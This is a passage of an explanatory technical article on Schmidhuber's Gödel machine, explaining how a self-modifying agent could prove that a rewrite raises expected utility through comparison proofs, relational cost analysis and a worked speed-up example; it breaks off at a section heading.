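# Proving that a self-modification helps without computing expected utilities

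## The self-modifying agent and the theorem it must prove

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts in some environment and can rewrite its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites. Such an agent needs an acceptance gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. In *Gödel Machines* (first released in 2003 and revised until 2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict one. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, carries out a rewrite only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite serves its goals better than carrying on unchanged.

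Self-modifying agents now exist, but they accept changes without a proof that the changes help. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which an AI agent proposes a code patch, a new prompt or a new version of its underlying model, and a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer determines whether to apply it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one coding agent that raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of software-repair tasks by editing its own codebase. Another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the central requirement, a proof of higher utility, and evaluates new versions on benchmarks instead, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out.

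The original design remains theoretical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to implement and attributes this to the structural complexity that complete self-reference requires. The design is interesting because it specifies precisely what an agent would have to prove, from its own assumptions, before changing itself.

### Expected utility, and why its value is out of reach

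"Better" needs a measure, and the Gödel machine uses expected utility: the average of an outcome's worth to the agent, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For an act $A$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of the outcome if the agent chooses $A$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

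The encyclopedia then changes the numbers but keeps the outcomes in the same order, assigning 4 to carrying the umbrella, 2 to getting wet, and 8 to walking dry and unburdened. Leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the agent should leave it. An agent therefore cannot in general rank two acts from the order of its preferences alone. It also needs to know something about how much better some outcomes are than others, even if it never calculates either act's expected utility.

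For a Gödel machine the outcomes are whole futures. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, gives this as the typical utility function:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\;\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete state, written as a string of bits, and $Env$ is the state of its environment. The sum adds up the rewards $r(\tau)$ from the present cycle, $time$, to the machine's last cycle, $T$. The symbol $E_\mu$ stands for the average over the environment's possible behaviours, under a probability distribution $\mu$. The machine may not know $T$ in advance, and it may be able to extend its life by acting well, which adds more rewards to the sum. A designer could choose a different function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

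The machine usually can't compute the formula's exact value, partly because it seldom has the true environment $\mu$. At most it has a set of candidates that includes $\mu$. Even when $\mu$ is known, the average can cover an enormous number of histories. An environment that sends one bit per cycle has about $10^{30}$ possible input histories after 100 cycles, each with its own probability and rewards.

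With a broad enough set of candidates, the problem can be uncomputable as well as large. The best-studied case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that weighs all computable environments at once. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that no program can compute AIXI's optimal behaviour. Nearly optimal behaviour can be uncomputable too. For at least one choice of weights, any policy within a certain fixed distance of the optimum is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can answer in general.

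A Gödel machine has to value particular programs, which is easier than finding the best possible behaviour but still hard. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers one definition of value under which the value of a policy is "lower semicomputable" if rewards are never negative. This means that a program can compute lower bounds that rise towards the true value, but it need not give any limit on how far these bounds are from it. Comparing the bounds computed so far for two policies therefore does not settle which policy has the higher value, since the smaller bound may later rise above the other.

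*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that the best achievable value becomes computable when the environment follows a known, computable probability distribution and later rewards count for less in a computable way. The program can then stop the sum at a point after which all the remaining rewards together make only a negligible difference. But computable means only that the calculation eventually finishes, and it could take far longer than the machine will last.

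The other reason is that the rewards depend on everything the agent will later do, including how it will rewrite itself. To calculate the exact value of carrying on unchanged, the agent would have to predict which improvements it would later find and how much reward each would earn. Schmidhuber uses proofs instead of trials because, he observes, evaluating a single behaviour by living it would in principle take the agent's entire life, leaving no time to use the result.

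### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs in discrete cycles. In each cycle, the hardware executes an elementary operation, which changes the state $s$ and may affect the environment. The state includes a clock, the inputs from the environment, the outputs to it, and the software $p$ currently running.

At the start, $p$ has two main components, which share the processor. The initial problem solver turns inputs from the environment into outputs. It can be any existing method, and it receives a fixed fraction of the computing time. The proof searcher uses the rest. It runs proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, and the order in which it runs them determines how long the search takes. It searches for a switch program, which would carry out some rewrite, together with a proof that running this program is worthwhile.

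The following definitions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for an algorithm to check their use. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

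Consistency is important to this design because an inconsistent system proves every statement. A Gödel machine with inconsistent axioms could find a valid proof in favour of any switch program, including one that erased the machine's useful code.

Proof techniques can extend the proof only through a small set of special instructions. One appends an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, and a third reads part of the machine's memory and records its contents as a theorem. Schmidhuber designed these instructions so that no invalid step can enter the proof. Verification therefore takes almost no computation, and the proof's reliability depends mainly on the axioms, which come in six kinds.

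| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the machine's state changes from one cycle to the next | The instruction pointer advances by a fixed amount unless there is a jump or an overflow |
| Reward | The costs of computations and actions, and the inputs that count as reward or punishment | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
| Environment | Known or assumed limits on how inputs respond to outputs | The environment follows an unknown but computable distribution |
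| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory, statistics and the handling of bit strings | The ordinary axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of memory in the first cycle, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The expected-reward formula above |

The environment axioms leave the designer the most freedom. They can be as weak as the example in the table or as strong as a complete, deterministic description of the world. The uncertainty axioms are Schmidhuber's answer to the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world. They let the machine prove how likely an event is without proving that it will happen. For example, the machine can prove that, given a certain state, a certain input will arrive within 15,597 cycles with probability above 0.998, and then reason from there to expected rewards.

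The initial-state axioms can describe the software that contains them, despite the apparent circularity, because a program can include a subprogram that prints the whole program.

### Two futures that differ in one bit

The switch program sits in memory as inert data until a single bit, the *switchbit*, changes from 0 to 1. That reduces the question of whether to make a particular rewrite, out of all the possible ones, to the question of what value one bit should have. The target theorem, the statement that the machine must prove before a rewrite, is an inequality. Schmidhuber writes it as

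$$u[\,s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\; Env(t_1)\,] \;>\; u[\,s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\; Env(t_1)\,]$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "with this bit set to this value". Both sides therefore start from the same machine and environment at time $t_1$ and differ only in the *switchbit*. The switch program takes over on the left, while the present software continues on the right.

If the machine keeps its present software, the proof searcher continues looking for other switch programs and might find a better one. The right-hand side accounts for this, so *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes the theorem as a comparison of two lifelong utility paths rather than of the current program with one candidate. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, a switch for which the machine has proved the theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce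 an alternative. He calls this global optimality. He also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change does no harm.

Both sides of the comparison use the machine's current utility function, $u$. A switch program may replace $u$ along with everything else, but the proof must show that the switch is worthwhile under the current $u$. Adopting a new function that merely assigns huge rewards therefore wouldn't help justify the switch.

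The theorem needs the label $t_1$ because checking and switching take time. Suppose that a proof technique completes its proof at cycle 1,000,000. If the theorem described the machine's state at that same cycle, it would be about the past before the machine could act on it. The proof therefore has to establish what it needs about the machine's state at a slightly later moment, say cycle 1,010,000. Schmidhuber gives an example with a delay of similar size, in which an instruction that reads four bits of memory starts at cycle 7,770,000 and returns a theorem with the time label 7,775,555, because reading the clock and making sure that the bits will not change also take cycles.

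An instruction named *check* handles the last stage:

1. It tests whether the last theorem in the current proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. If so, it tests whether enough time remains to set the *switchbit* before the clock reaches $t_1$. If not, it stops, and nothing changes.
3. Otherwise it sets the *switchbit* to 1, and from then on the switch is unstoppable.
4. It watches the clock until $t_1$ has passed, so that the condition in the theorem really did hold at $t_1$.
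5. It hands control to the switch program, which may rewrite anything except what the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock and the inputs.

A machine that misses the deadline cannot simply reuse the old theorem, because the utility of a change depends on how much of the machine's lifetime remains. A rewrite that would produce a net gain over a million cycles may not do so over a thousand. The time needed to complete the switch and run the switch program also lowers the left-hand side, since it uses up part of the remaining lifetime.

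The difficulty of proving such a theorem depends on the task and the axioms. Schmidhuber constructs an easy case in which the initial problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase, during which it receives no reward, and the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

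More generally, Schmidhuber writes in section 4.4 of the 2006 version of *Gödel Machines* that a proof technique can succeed without calculating what either option is worth, since "it just needs to determine which is higher". His only example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, and he does not write out the proof. But the form of the target theorem allows such a comparison. In another version of the paper, he calls the two utilities $Q^1$ and $Q^2$, and the theorem ends in $Q^1 > Q^2$. A proof can establish that inequality without assigning a number to either utility.

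## Why two options can be ranked without valuing either

To prove that $Q^1 > Q^2$, an agent only has to show that the difference $Q^1 - Q^2$ is positive. A formal proof that one option has higher expected utility than another, called a comparison proof, therefore doesn't have to determine either utility or the margin, which is the size of the difference between them.

When both expected utilities are finite, the difference between the two averages equals the average of the differences:

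$$EU(A) - EU(B) = E[\,U_A - U_B\,]$$

A proof can therefore work with the difference from the start. An agent can determine the sign of the difference in at least four ways, which require different kinds of knowledge.

### Four ways to prove which option is better

The most direct way to rank two options is to bound each one separately. Suppose an agent can prove that new code will earn at least 60 and that its old code will earn at most 55. Then the new code is better, even if the agent doesn't know whether it will earn 60 or 6,000. The proof requires a lower bound on the better option and an upper bound on the other. The rising lower bounds in the previous section don't provide that upper bound.

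The bounds have to be tighter when the margin is smaller, because their errors must add up to less than the margin. Suppose the old code is worth 55 and the new code 60, but the agent's upper bound for the old code is 3 too high and its lower bound for the new code is 3 too low. The errors total 6 and the margin is only 5, so the agent knows that the old code earns at most 58 and the new code at least 57, which doesn't rank them. If the options are exactly equal, tightening the bounds will never show this, and for some ties no computation can.

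Separate bounds work badly when a large uncertainty affects both options equally. Suppose an agent will receive the same reward $R$ from its environment whichever code it runs, and knows only that the average of $R$ lies between 0 and 1,000,000. The old code uses computation worth 40 and the new code computation worth 25. The bounds for the old code are −40 and 999,960, and those for the new code are −25 and 999,975, so they overlap almost completely. But subtraction removes the unknown part:

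$$(R - 25) - (R - 40) = 15$$

Schmidhuber's subroutine example has this form, since the speed-up may be provably worthwhile "no matter what is the precise utility of the switch". The agent must still prove that $R$ is the same for both options, at least on average. If the environment reacts to faster answers, $R$ may change, which would make the subtraction invalid. $R$ must also be added to the rest of each option's value. If the options are instead worth $3R$ and $2R$, the agent has to know that $R$ is positive to prefer the first.

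Even without a common part, an agent can sometimes match the possible futures of the two options so that the new code never does worse. Suppose the environment is of type A, B or C, with unknown probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. The old code would achieve utilities of 2, 10 and 50 in these environments, and the new code 3, 10 and 54. The new code's expected utility is therefore higher by $p_A + 4p_C$, which is positive unless $p_B = 1$, so the agent only needs to know that type B is not certain.

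Matching also works when the options have different chances of success. Suppose the old code succeeds at a task with probability 0.3 and the new code with probability 0.5, and success has an unknown positive value. Suppose also that a single random number between 0 and 1 decides both attempts. The old code succeeds if the number is below 0.3 and the new code if it is below 0.5, so the new code succeeds whenever the old code does.

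Probability theorists call this kind of matching a coupling. *A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs* (2018) defines a coupling of two distributions as a distribution over pairs of outcomes in which each member of the pair, taken alone, follows its original distribution. The two versions of the code don't actually have to share random numbers, because an option's expected utility depends only on its own distribution. One rule in that logic lets a proof treat two random choices with equal odds as if both went left or both went right, which leaves two cases instead of four. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) presents a similar logic in which every statement describes two programs at once.

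*Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (2017) studies the expected distance between the outputs of two programs, which depends on the coupling, and a single good coupling is enough to prove a bound. The signed difference in expected utility is the same under every coupling, as long as both expected utilities are finite, so a good coupling only makes the sign easy to see. If the new code does worse in some of the matched futures, the agent has to weigh those losses against the gains, which requires knowing more about the probabilities.

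The remaining way is to compare the options one step at a time. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the expected reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, and let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The policy improvement theorem, which *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) takes from the field's standard textbook, concerns a new policy $\pi'$. If

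$$q_\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \ge v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

then $v_{\pi'}(s) \ge v_\pi(s)$ for every state $s$. In any state where the condition holds with >, the new policy is strictly better.

The proof replaces the old policy $\pi$ with the new policy $\pi'$ one step at a time. By assumption, using $\pi'$ for one step and then returning to $\pi$ is at least as good as using $\pi$ throughout. The second step still follows $\pi$, so by the same assumption, switching that step to $\pi'$ makes the outcome no worse in expectation. Repeating this eventually replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ at every future step.

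Suppose a delivery agent makes three trips a day. Using a new route for just one trip, then going back to the old code, changes the expected reward by +2 on the first trip, 0 on the second and +1 on the third, whatever state the trip starts in. The theorem then shows that using the new routes on all three trips is better than using the old ones.

The performance difference lemma gives the size of the gain as well. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it back to Howard in 1960. In one common form it is

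$$v_{\pi'}(s_0) - v_\pi(s_0) = E_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(q_\pi(s_t,a_t) - v_\pi(s_t)\big)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The average covers the states and actions that occur when the agent follows the new policy. The difference inside the sum is the advantage, which is the gain from taking one new action and then returning to the old policy.

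*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals the reward at that step, plus $\gamma v_\pi(s_{t+1})$, minus $v_\pi(s_t)$. In the sum of the weighted advantages, each later value of $v_\pi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave the new policy's total reward minus $v_\pi(s_0)$.

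The same sum works without discounting when there are finitely many steps, so the delivery agent gains 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 a day, whether the old code earns 10 or 10,000. The lemma also allows losses at some steps. If the second trip's change were −0.5, the policy improvement theorem would no longer apply, but the lemma would still give a gain of 2.5. To use the lemma, the agent must know something about which states the new policy will visit. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses a version that swaps the roles of the two policies. It averages over the states that the old policy visits, which an agent can observe, but it needs the new policy's $q$-values.

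Both results contain $v_\pi$, which the agent may be unable to compute but also may not need to. If the old and new actions lead to the same next state, the unknown value of that state cancels, and the advantage is the difference between two immediate rewards. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a more general lemma in which any reference function $V$ can replace $v_\pi$. An agent can therefore choose a convenient $V$ and check two conditions in every state. The next reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state must average at least the current $V$ under the new policy, and at most the current $V$ under the old one. If both conditions hold, the new policy is worth at least $V$ and the old policy at most $V$, even if $V$ is not the true value of any policy.

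### Ranking is not easier in general

Ranking is easier than valuing in these examples, but not in general. If an agent could rank any option against reference options of any known value, it could use those rankings to narrow down the option's value. Such reference options exist for every value on the scale. If the worst possible outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise has expected utility $p$.

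The agent could then find the value of any option by bisection. It would rank the option against the lottery worth 0.5, and then against the one worth 0.75 if the option was better or 0.25 if it was worse. Each ranking halves the interval containing the value, so ten rankings leave an interval of width 1/1024. An option worth 0.3, for example, ends up between roughly 0.2998 and 0.3008.

A procedure that could rank any option against any lottery could therefore also value any option, needing only ten rankings for three decimal places. If valuing an option that precisely is infeasible, at least some of those rankings must be infeasible too. Likewise, if no program can approximate the value of every option, no program can rank every option against every lottery.

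The argument relies on reference lotteries that have nothing in common with the option under study. A lottery worth 0.5 does not contain the unknown reward $R$, so $R$ does not cancel, and the lottery's outcomes do not match up with the software's possible futures. Cancellation, matching and step-by-step comparison all save work by using what the two options share. When they share nothing, the agent can only bound each option's value separately, which takes little computation only when the values are far apart.

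A self-modifying agent compares options that have much in common. The two futures in its target theorem initially differ by only one bit. If the switch program replaces a single subroutine, the rest of the code stays the same, and the two versions will do much the same things as long as they receive the same inputs. But one different decision early on can take them into different situations, after which very little may cancel when the two are compared.

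### How program analysis compares two versions of a program

Computer scientists have developed methods of this kind for a simpler quantity than expected utility, the running cost of a program. The cost can be the number of steps, the memory used or any other resource that a program consumes as it runs. Relational cost analysis looks for a number $r$ such that

$$cost(t_1) - cost(t_2) \le r$$

for two programs $t_1$ and $t_2$, or for two runs of one program on different inputs. If $r$ is zero, $t_1$ is never more expensive than $t_2$. If $r$ is negative, it is always cheaper.

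Qu, Gaboardi and Garg (2019), in *Relational Cost Analysis for Functional-Imperative Programs*, give two reasons for bounding the difference between two programs' costs directly. It can be easier, because the analysis can concentrate on what differs. For example, the cost of a complicated program may be very hard to determine, but two copies of it differ in cost by 0. It can also be more precise. When merge sort, a standard sorting method, runs on two lists of length $n$ that differ in at most $k$ places, a direct analysis bounds the difference in cost by the order of $n(1 + \log k)$. Separate analyses of the two runs give only a bound of the order of $n \log n$. For lists of about a million items that differ in one place, these bounds are $n$ and about $20n$, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

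The analysis works through both programs in parallel and assigns a relative cost of 0 wherever they evaluate the same expression on the same inputs. Suppose a program applies one function to all 1,000 cells of an array, and the function's cost varies by at most 5 units across inputs. If two runs start from arrays that differ in 3 cells, their costs differ by at most 15. If the runs instead apply two different functions whose costs may differ by up to 5 on any cell, the bound rises to 5,000. Rewriting a subroutine that an agent uses everywhere resembles the second case, because every call can add to the difference.

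When the two programs no longer have the same structure, the analysis bounds each one's cost separately and subtracts the minimum cost of one from the maximum cost of the other. It can switch to this method partway through a proof. Qu and colleagues give the example of a program that reads an array of true and false values and stops at the first "true". On two unrelated arrays of 1,000 cells, one run might stop at once while the other reads everything, so the bound on the difference is about 1,000 iterations. But if the arrays first differ 10 cells from the end, the runs are identical up to there, and separate bounds are needed only for the last 10 iterations.

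Çiçek, Qu and colleagues (2018) implemented a checker for such proofs and reported results for 16 example programs in *Bidirectional Type Checking for Relational Properties*. Checking each example took less than a second on a desktop processor, and merge sort took 0.40 seconds. The programmer had to state the cost bounds on each top-level function beforehand. Merge sort also needed a mathematical lemma, which the researchers supplied as an axiom. Most examples concern one program on two inputs. An exception is a pair of search functions, one of which scans a list from the front and the other from the back.

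Rewrites that reorganise a program are harder to handle, because many of these systems require both programs to follow the same control flow. *A Relational Logic for Higher-Order Programs* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) relaxes this requirement by combining rules that advance both programs with rules that advance only one. A large change can also be split into a chain of small ones. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) proves that optimised machine code is equivalent to the original by comparing each successive version with the one before, which is easier than comparing the first with the last.

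*Decalf* (2023) bounds the number of steps a program takes by comparing it with a simpler program instead of a number. For example, insertion sort makes at most $n^2$ comparisons on a list of $n$ items. The proof that insertion sort "is less than or equal to" the simpler program shows that both return the same result and that insertion sort takes no more steps. This is useful for an agent that wants to replace a subroutine with a faster one without changing what the subroutine does.

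*Differential Cost Analysis with Simultaneous Potentials and Anti-potentials* (Žikelić, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents a form of differential cost analysis that doesn't need to align the two programs. It looks for a threshold $t$ such that the new version costs at most $t$ more than the old one on every permitted input. To find $t$, the method attaches a number to every state of each program.

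For the new version, this number is a potential, written $\phi$. It works like a budget that is large enough to pay for the rest of the run. At each step from a state $c$ to the next state $c'$,

$$\phi(c) \ge \phi(c') + \text{cost of the step},$$

and $\phi$ must not be negative when the program ends. The potential at the start is therefore an upper bound on the total cost. For the old version, the number is an anti-potential, $\chi$, which satisfies the reverse inequality at each step and must not be positive at the end. At the start it is a lower bound on the total cost. The difference $\phi^{new} - \chi^{old}$ at the start then bounds the extra cost of the new version.

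Their main example is a procedure named *join*, which takes two arrays of lengths $a$ and $b$, each between 1 and 100, and calls a function on every pair of elements. The revision swaps the inner and outer loops and raises the cost of each call from 1 to 2. The proof runs as follows:

1. The new version makes $a \times b$ calls that cost 2 each. A potential that starts at $2ab$ and falls by 2 with each call reaches 0 at the end.
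2. The old version makes the same number of calls at a cost of 1. An anti-potential that starts at $ab$ and falls by 1 with each call also reaches 0.
3. The extra cost is therefore at most $2ab - ab = ab$, which is never more than 100 × 100 = 10,000.

Reversing the roles of the bounds shows that the extra cost is also at least $ab$. A threshold of 9,999 is therefore too low, because the extra cost for two arrays of length 100 is at least 10,000. The lower bound also ranks the versions. Since $ab$ is at least 1, reverting from the revised version to the original would reduce the cost on every permitted input. A fixed bound on each version's cost could not have shown this, because the possible costs, 1 to 10,000 and 2 to 20,000, overlap heavily. The proof works because it compares the versions on the same input.

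The method finds the potential, the anti-potential and the threshold together. It assumes that $\phi$ and $\chi$ are polynomials in the program's variables, turns the conditions into linear constraints, and uses a standard solver to find the smallest $t$. In a test on 19 pairs of short programs, it found a tight threshold for 14, meaning that no smaller whole number would work. Each pair took between 0.7 and 4.3 seconds. The results for the other five pairs are given below.

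| Program pair | Largest true difference in cost | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleMultipleDep | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| SimpleSingle2 | 100 | 197 |
| ddec | 0 | 73,896.4 |
| Ex5 | 100 | None |
| Ex7 | 1 | None |

Žikelić and colleagues trace all five to the same limitation. A tight bound for these programs has to distinguish cases, for example by taking the larger of two expressions, and a single polynomial can't do this. When they modified *ddec* to remove the need for cases, the method found the exact answer, 0.

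An agent that used this method to decide which changes to accept would sometimes reject harmless ones. The two versions of *ddec* cost the same, yet the method could not rule out an extra cost of almost 74,000. The method would not understate an increase in cost if both programs terminate and its description of their reachable states is correct. But the benchmark programs were only 10 to 20 lines long, and the researchers had to strengthen that description by hand for two of them. An agent's complete software is far larger, and it interacts with an environment that the analysis leaves out.

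Finding a potential is harder than checking one, which only requires testing an inequality at each step. *CrossCheck I* (2026) uses this difference to bound the resources that single programs use. In one version of its logic, a small checker can validate a bound using only integer arithmetic, and the proof assistant Lean 4 has verified the checker. The Gödel machine also relies on this kind of checking, which takes little computation.

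### Ranking gambles that have no expected utility

Everything so far assumes that both options have a finite expected utility. Some gambles don't, yet one such gamble can be clearly better than another. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads and receives $2^n$ units of utility if that happens on toss $n$. This has probability $1/2^n$, so every possible $n$ adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The Petrograd game has the same rules but gives one more unit in every case. It is obviously better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expected utilities cannot rank it higher.

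The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory in 2008 to deal with such cases. For two gambles that pay $a_i$ and $b_i$ in state $i$, which has probability $p_i$, the theory takes the average of the differences:

$$REU(A,B) = \sum_i p_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

It recommends $A$ over $B$ if this sum is positive. When both expected utilities are finite, the sum equals the difference between them, so the theory agrees with expected utility theory. For Petrograd against St Petersburg, the difference is 1 in every state, so the sum is 1 and the theory ranks Petrograd higher.

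The theory also covers gambles whose expected utility is undefined. In the Pasadena game, devised by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, the payoffs alternate between gains and losses, and successive outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected utility. The total depends on the order of addition, and nothing in the game determines an order. The Altadena game pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state. Its expected utility is also undefined, but its relative expectation over Pasadena is 1.

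A Gödel machine with Schmidhuber's target theorem could not use such a result directly, because the theorem compares two utilities, which requires both to exist. The machine's designer would have to replace the comparison with a statement about the average difference.

Relative expectation theory still leaves many gambles unranked. Comparing the Pasadena game with a certain payoff of zero gives the game's original series, whose sum depends on the order of its terms. The theory's results also depend on how the two gambles' payoffs line up across states. If the same coin tosses decide two St Petersburg games, their payoffs are always equal and the relative expectation is 0. If each game has its own coin, the expected gains and expected losses from choosing one game over the other are both infinite, so the theory gives no ranking, even though both games offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

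## The speed-up proof, step by step

Schmidhuber remarks that making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast may be easy to justify, because the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime. The justification would be a speed-up proof, a comparison proof whose ground is that the new code does the same work in less time. Such a proof has five premises:

- The new subroutine returns the same outputs as the old one.
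- It saves at least a known amount of time.
- The switch costs at most a known number of steps.
- The machine will live long enough for the savings to exceed that cost.
- Extra time never lowers expected utility.

None of the proof's premises specifies how much reward the machine will earn. Most concern only its software and hardware, which the axioms describe in detail. The premise that extra time does no harm is usually the hardest to justify, because it also depends on the environment and the utility function.

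### The same outputs in less time

The computer scientist David Sands gave an exact meaning to "the same outputs, and never slower". Lancelot, Manzonetto and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Improvement*, state his definition in terms of contexts. A context $C$ is a program with a hole in it, and $C\langle t \rangle$ is the complete program that results from putting the code $t$ into the hole. New code improves on old code if, for every context $C$ and every number $k$,

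$$C\langle old \rangle \text{ stops after } k \text{ steps} \;\Rightarrow\; C\langle new \rangle \text{ stops after at most } k \text{ steps.}$$

The definition is stated only in terms of stopping, but it also covers outputs because it applies to every context. Suppose the old code returned "true" where the new code returned "false". A context that stops on "true" and runs forever on "false" would stop with the old code but not with the new code, which violates the condition.

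Checking every possible context is impossible, so a proof needs a condition that can be checked locally. *The Abstract Machinery of Interaction (Long Version)* (2020) offers one for machines in which each state has at most one successor. It pairs the states of two such machines so that the pairing holds as both run. If a run from one state in a pair stops, so does the run from the other, and the improved machine takes no more steps than the original. This condition suits a Gödel machine, whose hardware axioms describe how one state leads to the next.

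Sands's definition also allows a saving of zero, so the agent needs a separate proof that the new code is faster, such as a negative upper bound on the new running time minus the old. The methods of Qu and colleagues and Žikelić and colleagues look for such bounds.

A larger difficulty is that the contexts in Sands's definition cannot read a clock, whereas any proof technique in a Gödel machine can. Schmidhuber points out that the same proof technique can produce different proofs when it starts at different times, because the memory it reads has changed. A searcher with a faster subroutine will therefore not run exactly the same search as the old one. Even if every call to the subroutine returns the same output, the agent still has to show that getting the output earlier does no harm.

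### The break-even point

Suppose the machine has $L$ steps left to live, and the old code would spend a fraction $f$ of them in the subroutine. If the new subroutine is $s$ times as fast, the same work takes

$$(1-f)L + \frac{fL}{s} = L - f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)L$$

steps, which is a saving of $f(1-1/s)L$. If the switch costs $c$ steps, the machine comes out ahead when the saving is greater than $c$, which means that

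$$L > \frac{c}{f(1-1/s)}$$

Suppose a subroutine uses 20% of the running time, a new version is twice as fast, and switching to it takes a million steps. Work that used to take ten steps now takes nine, so the machine makes up for the switch after ten million steps. If it has $10^{12}$ steps left, it saves $10^{11}$, and the switch takes only a hundred-thousandth of that.

The cost $c$ covers the steps from $t_1$ until the new code is running. It doesn't include the search for the proof, because by $t_1$ the machine has already spent that time, whether it switches or not.

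| Case | $f$ | $s$ | $c$ | Break-even life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.2 | 2 | $10^6$ | $10^7$ |
| Subroutine takes no time at all | 0.2 | unlimited | $10^6$ | $5 \times 10^6$ |
| Agent can prove only crude bounds | 0.001 | 1.1 | $10^7$ | $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Rarely used subroutine | $10^{-9}$ | 2 | $10^6$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |

The agent doesn't need exact values for $f$, $s$ and $c$. In the third row, its only information is that the subroutine uses at least 0.1% of the running time, the new version is at least 1.1 times as fast, and the switch takes at most ten million steps. These bounds are far from the true values in the main example, but they are enough to prove a net saving because the machine still has $10^{12}$ steps left to run.

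The formula also applies to modifications that take much longer. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that lasts 100 years and spends 10 of them building faster hardware. The new hardware speeds up everything, so $f = 1$, and $c$ is 10 years if the machine does nothing else while building it. The machine gets more work done over its lifetime if the new hardware is more than about 1.11 times as fast as the old.

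### From saved steps to higher utility

So far the calculation concerns steps, while the target theorem concerns expected utility. The connection is simplest if each step of the old code's work earns the same average reward $v$, which is positive but unknown. After the switch in the main example, the machine has $L - c$ steps left, and each does as much work as $1/0.9$ of the old steps. The gain in expected utility is

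$$v\left(\frac{L-c}{0.9} - L\right) = \frac{v\,(0.1L - c)}{0.9}$$

This is positive for any positive $v$, as long as $L$ is more than ten times $c$, so the agent has to know that $v$ is positive but not how large it is.

When rewards are less regular, the proof has to compare the two futures directly. For the main example, it goes as follows:

1. At time $t_1$, the two futures start from the same state, apart from the *switchbit*.
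2. In one future, the switch program replaces the subroutine within a million steps and lets the rest of the old code resume where it stopped.
3. The new subroutine returns the same outputs, so the machine goes on to do the work that it would have done in the other future.
4. It finishes any stretch of work that would have taken the old code $n$ steps within $1{,}000{,}000 + 0.9n$ steps.
5. It therefore finishes everything that the old code would have done in $10^{12}$ steps with almost $10^{11}$ steps to spare.
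6. Extra time never lowers expected utility, so switching is at least as good as continuing. If the agent can also prove that the spare steps will raise expected utility, switching is better.

The third step assumes that the rest of the code doesn't respond to the clock in a way that matters. The last step is also complicated, because the switched machine starts a million steps late. It is still half a million steps behind when the old code would have done five million steps of work, and it catches up only at ten million. The agent must therefore prove either that a short initial delay does no harm or that the later gain outweighs the harm.

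### The alternative includes every later rewrite

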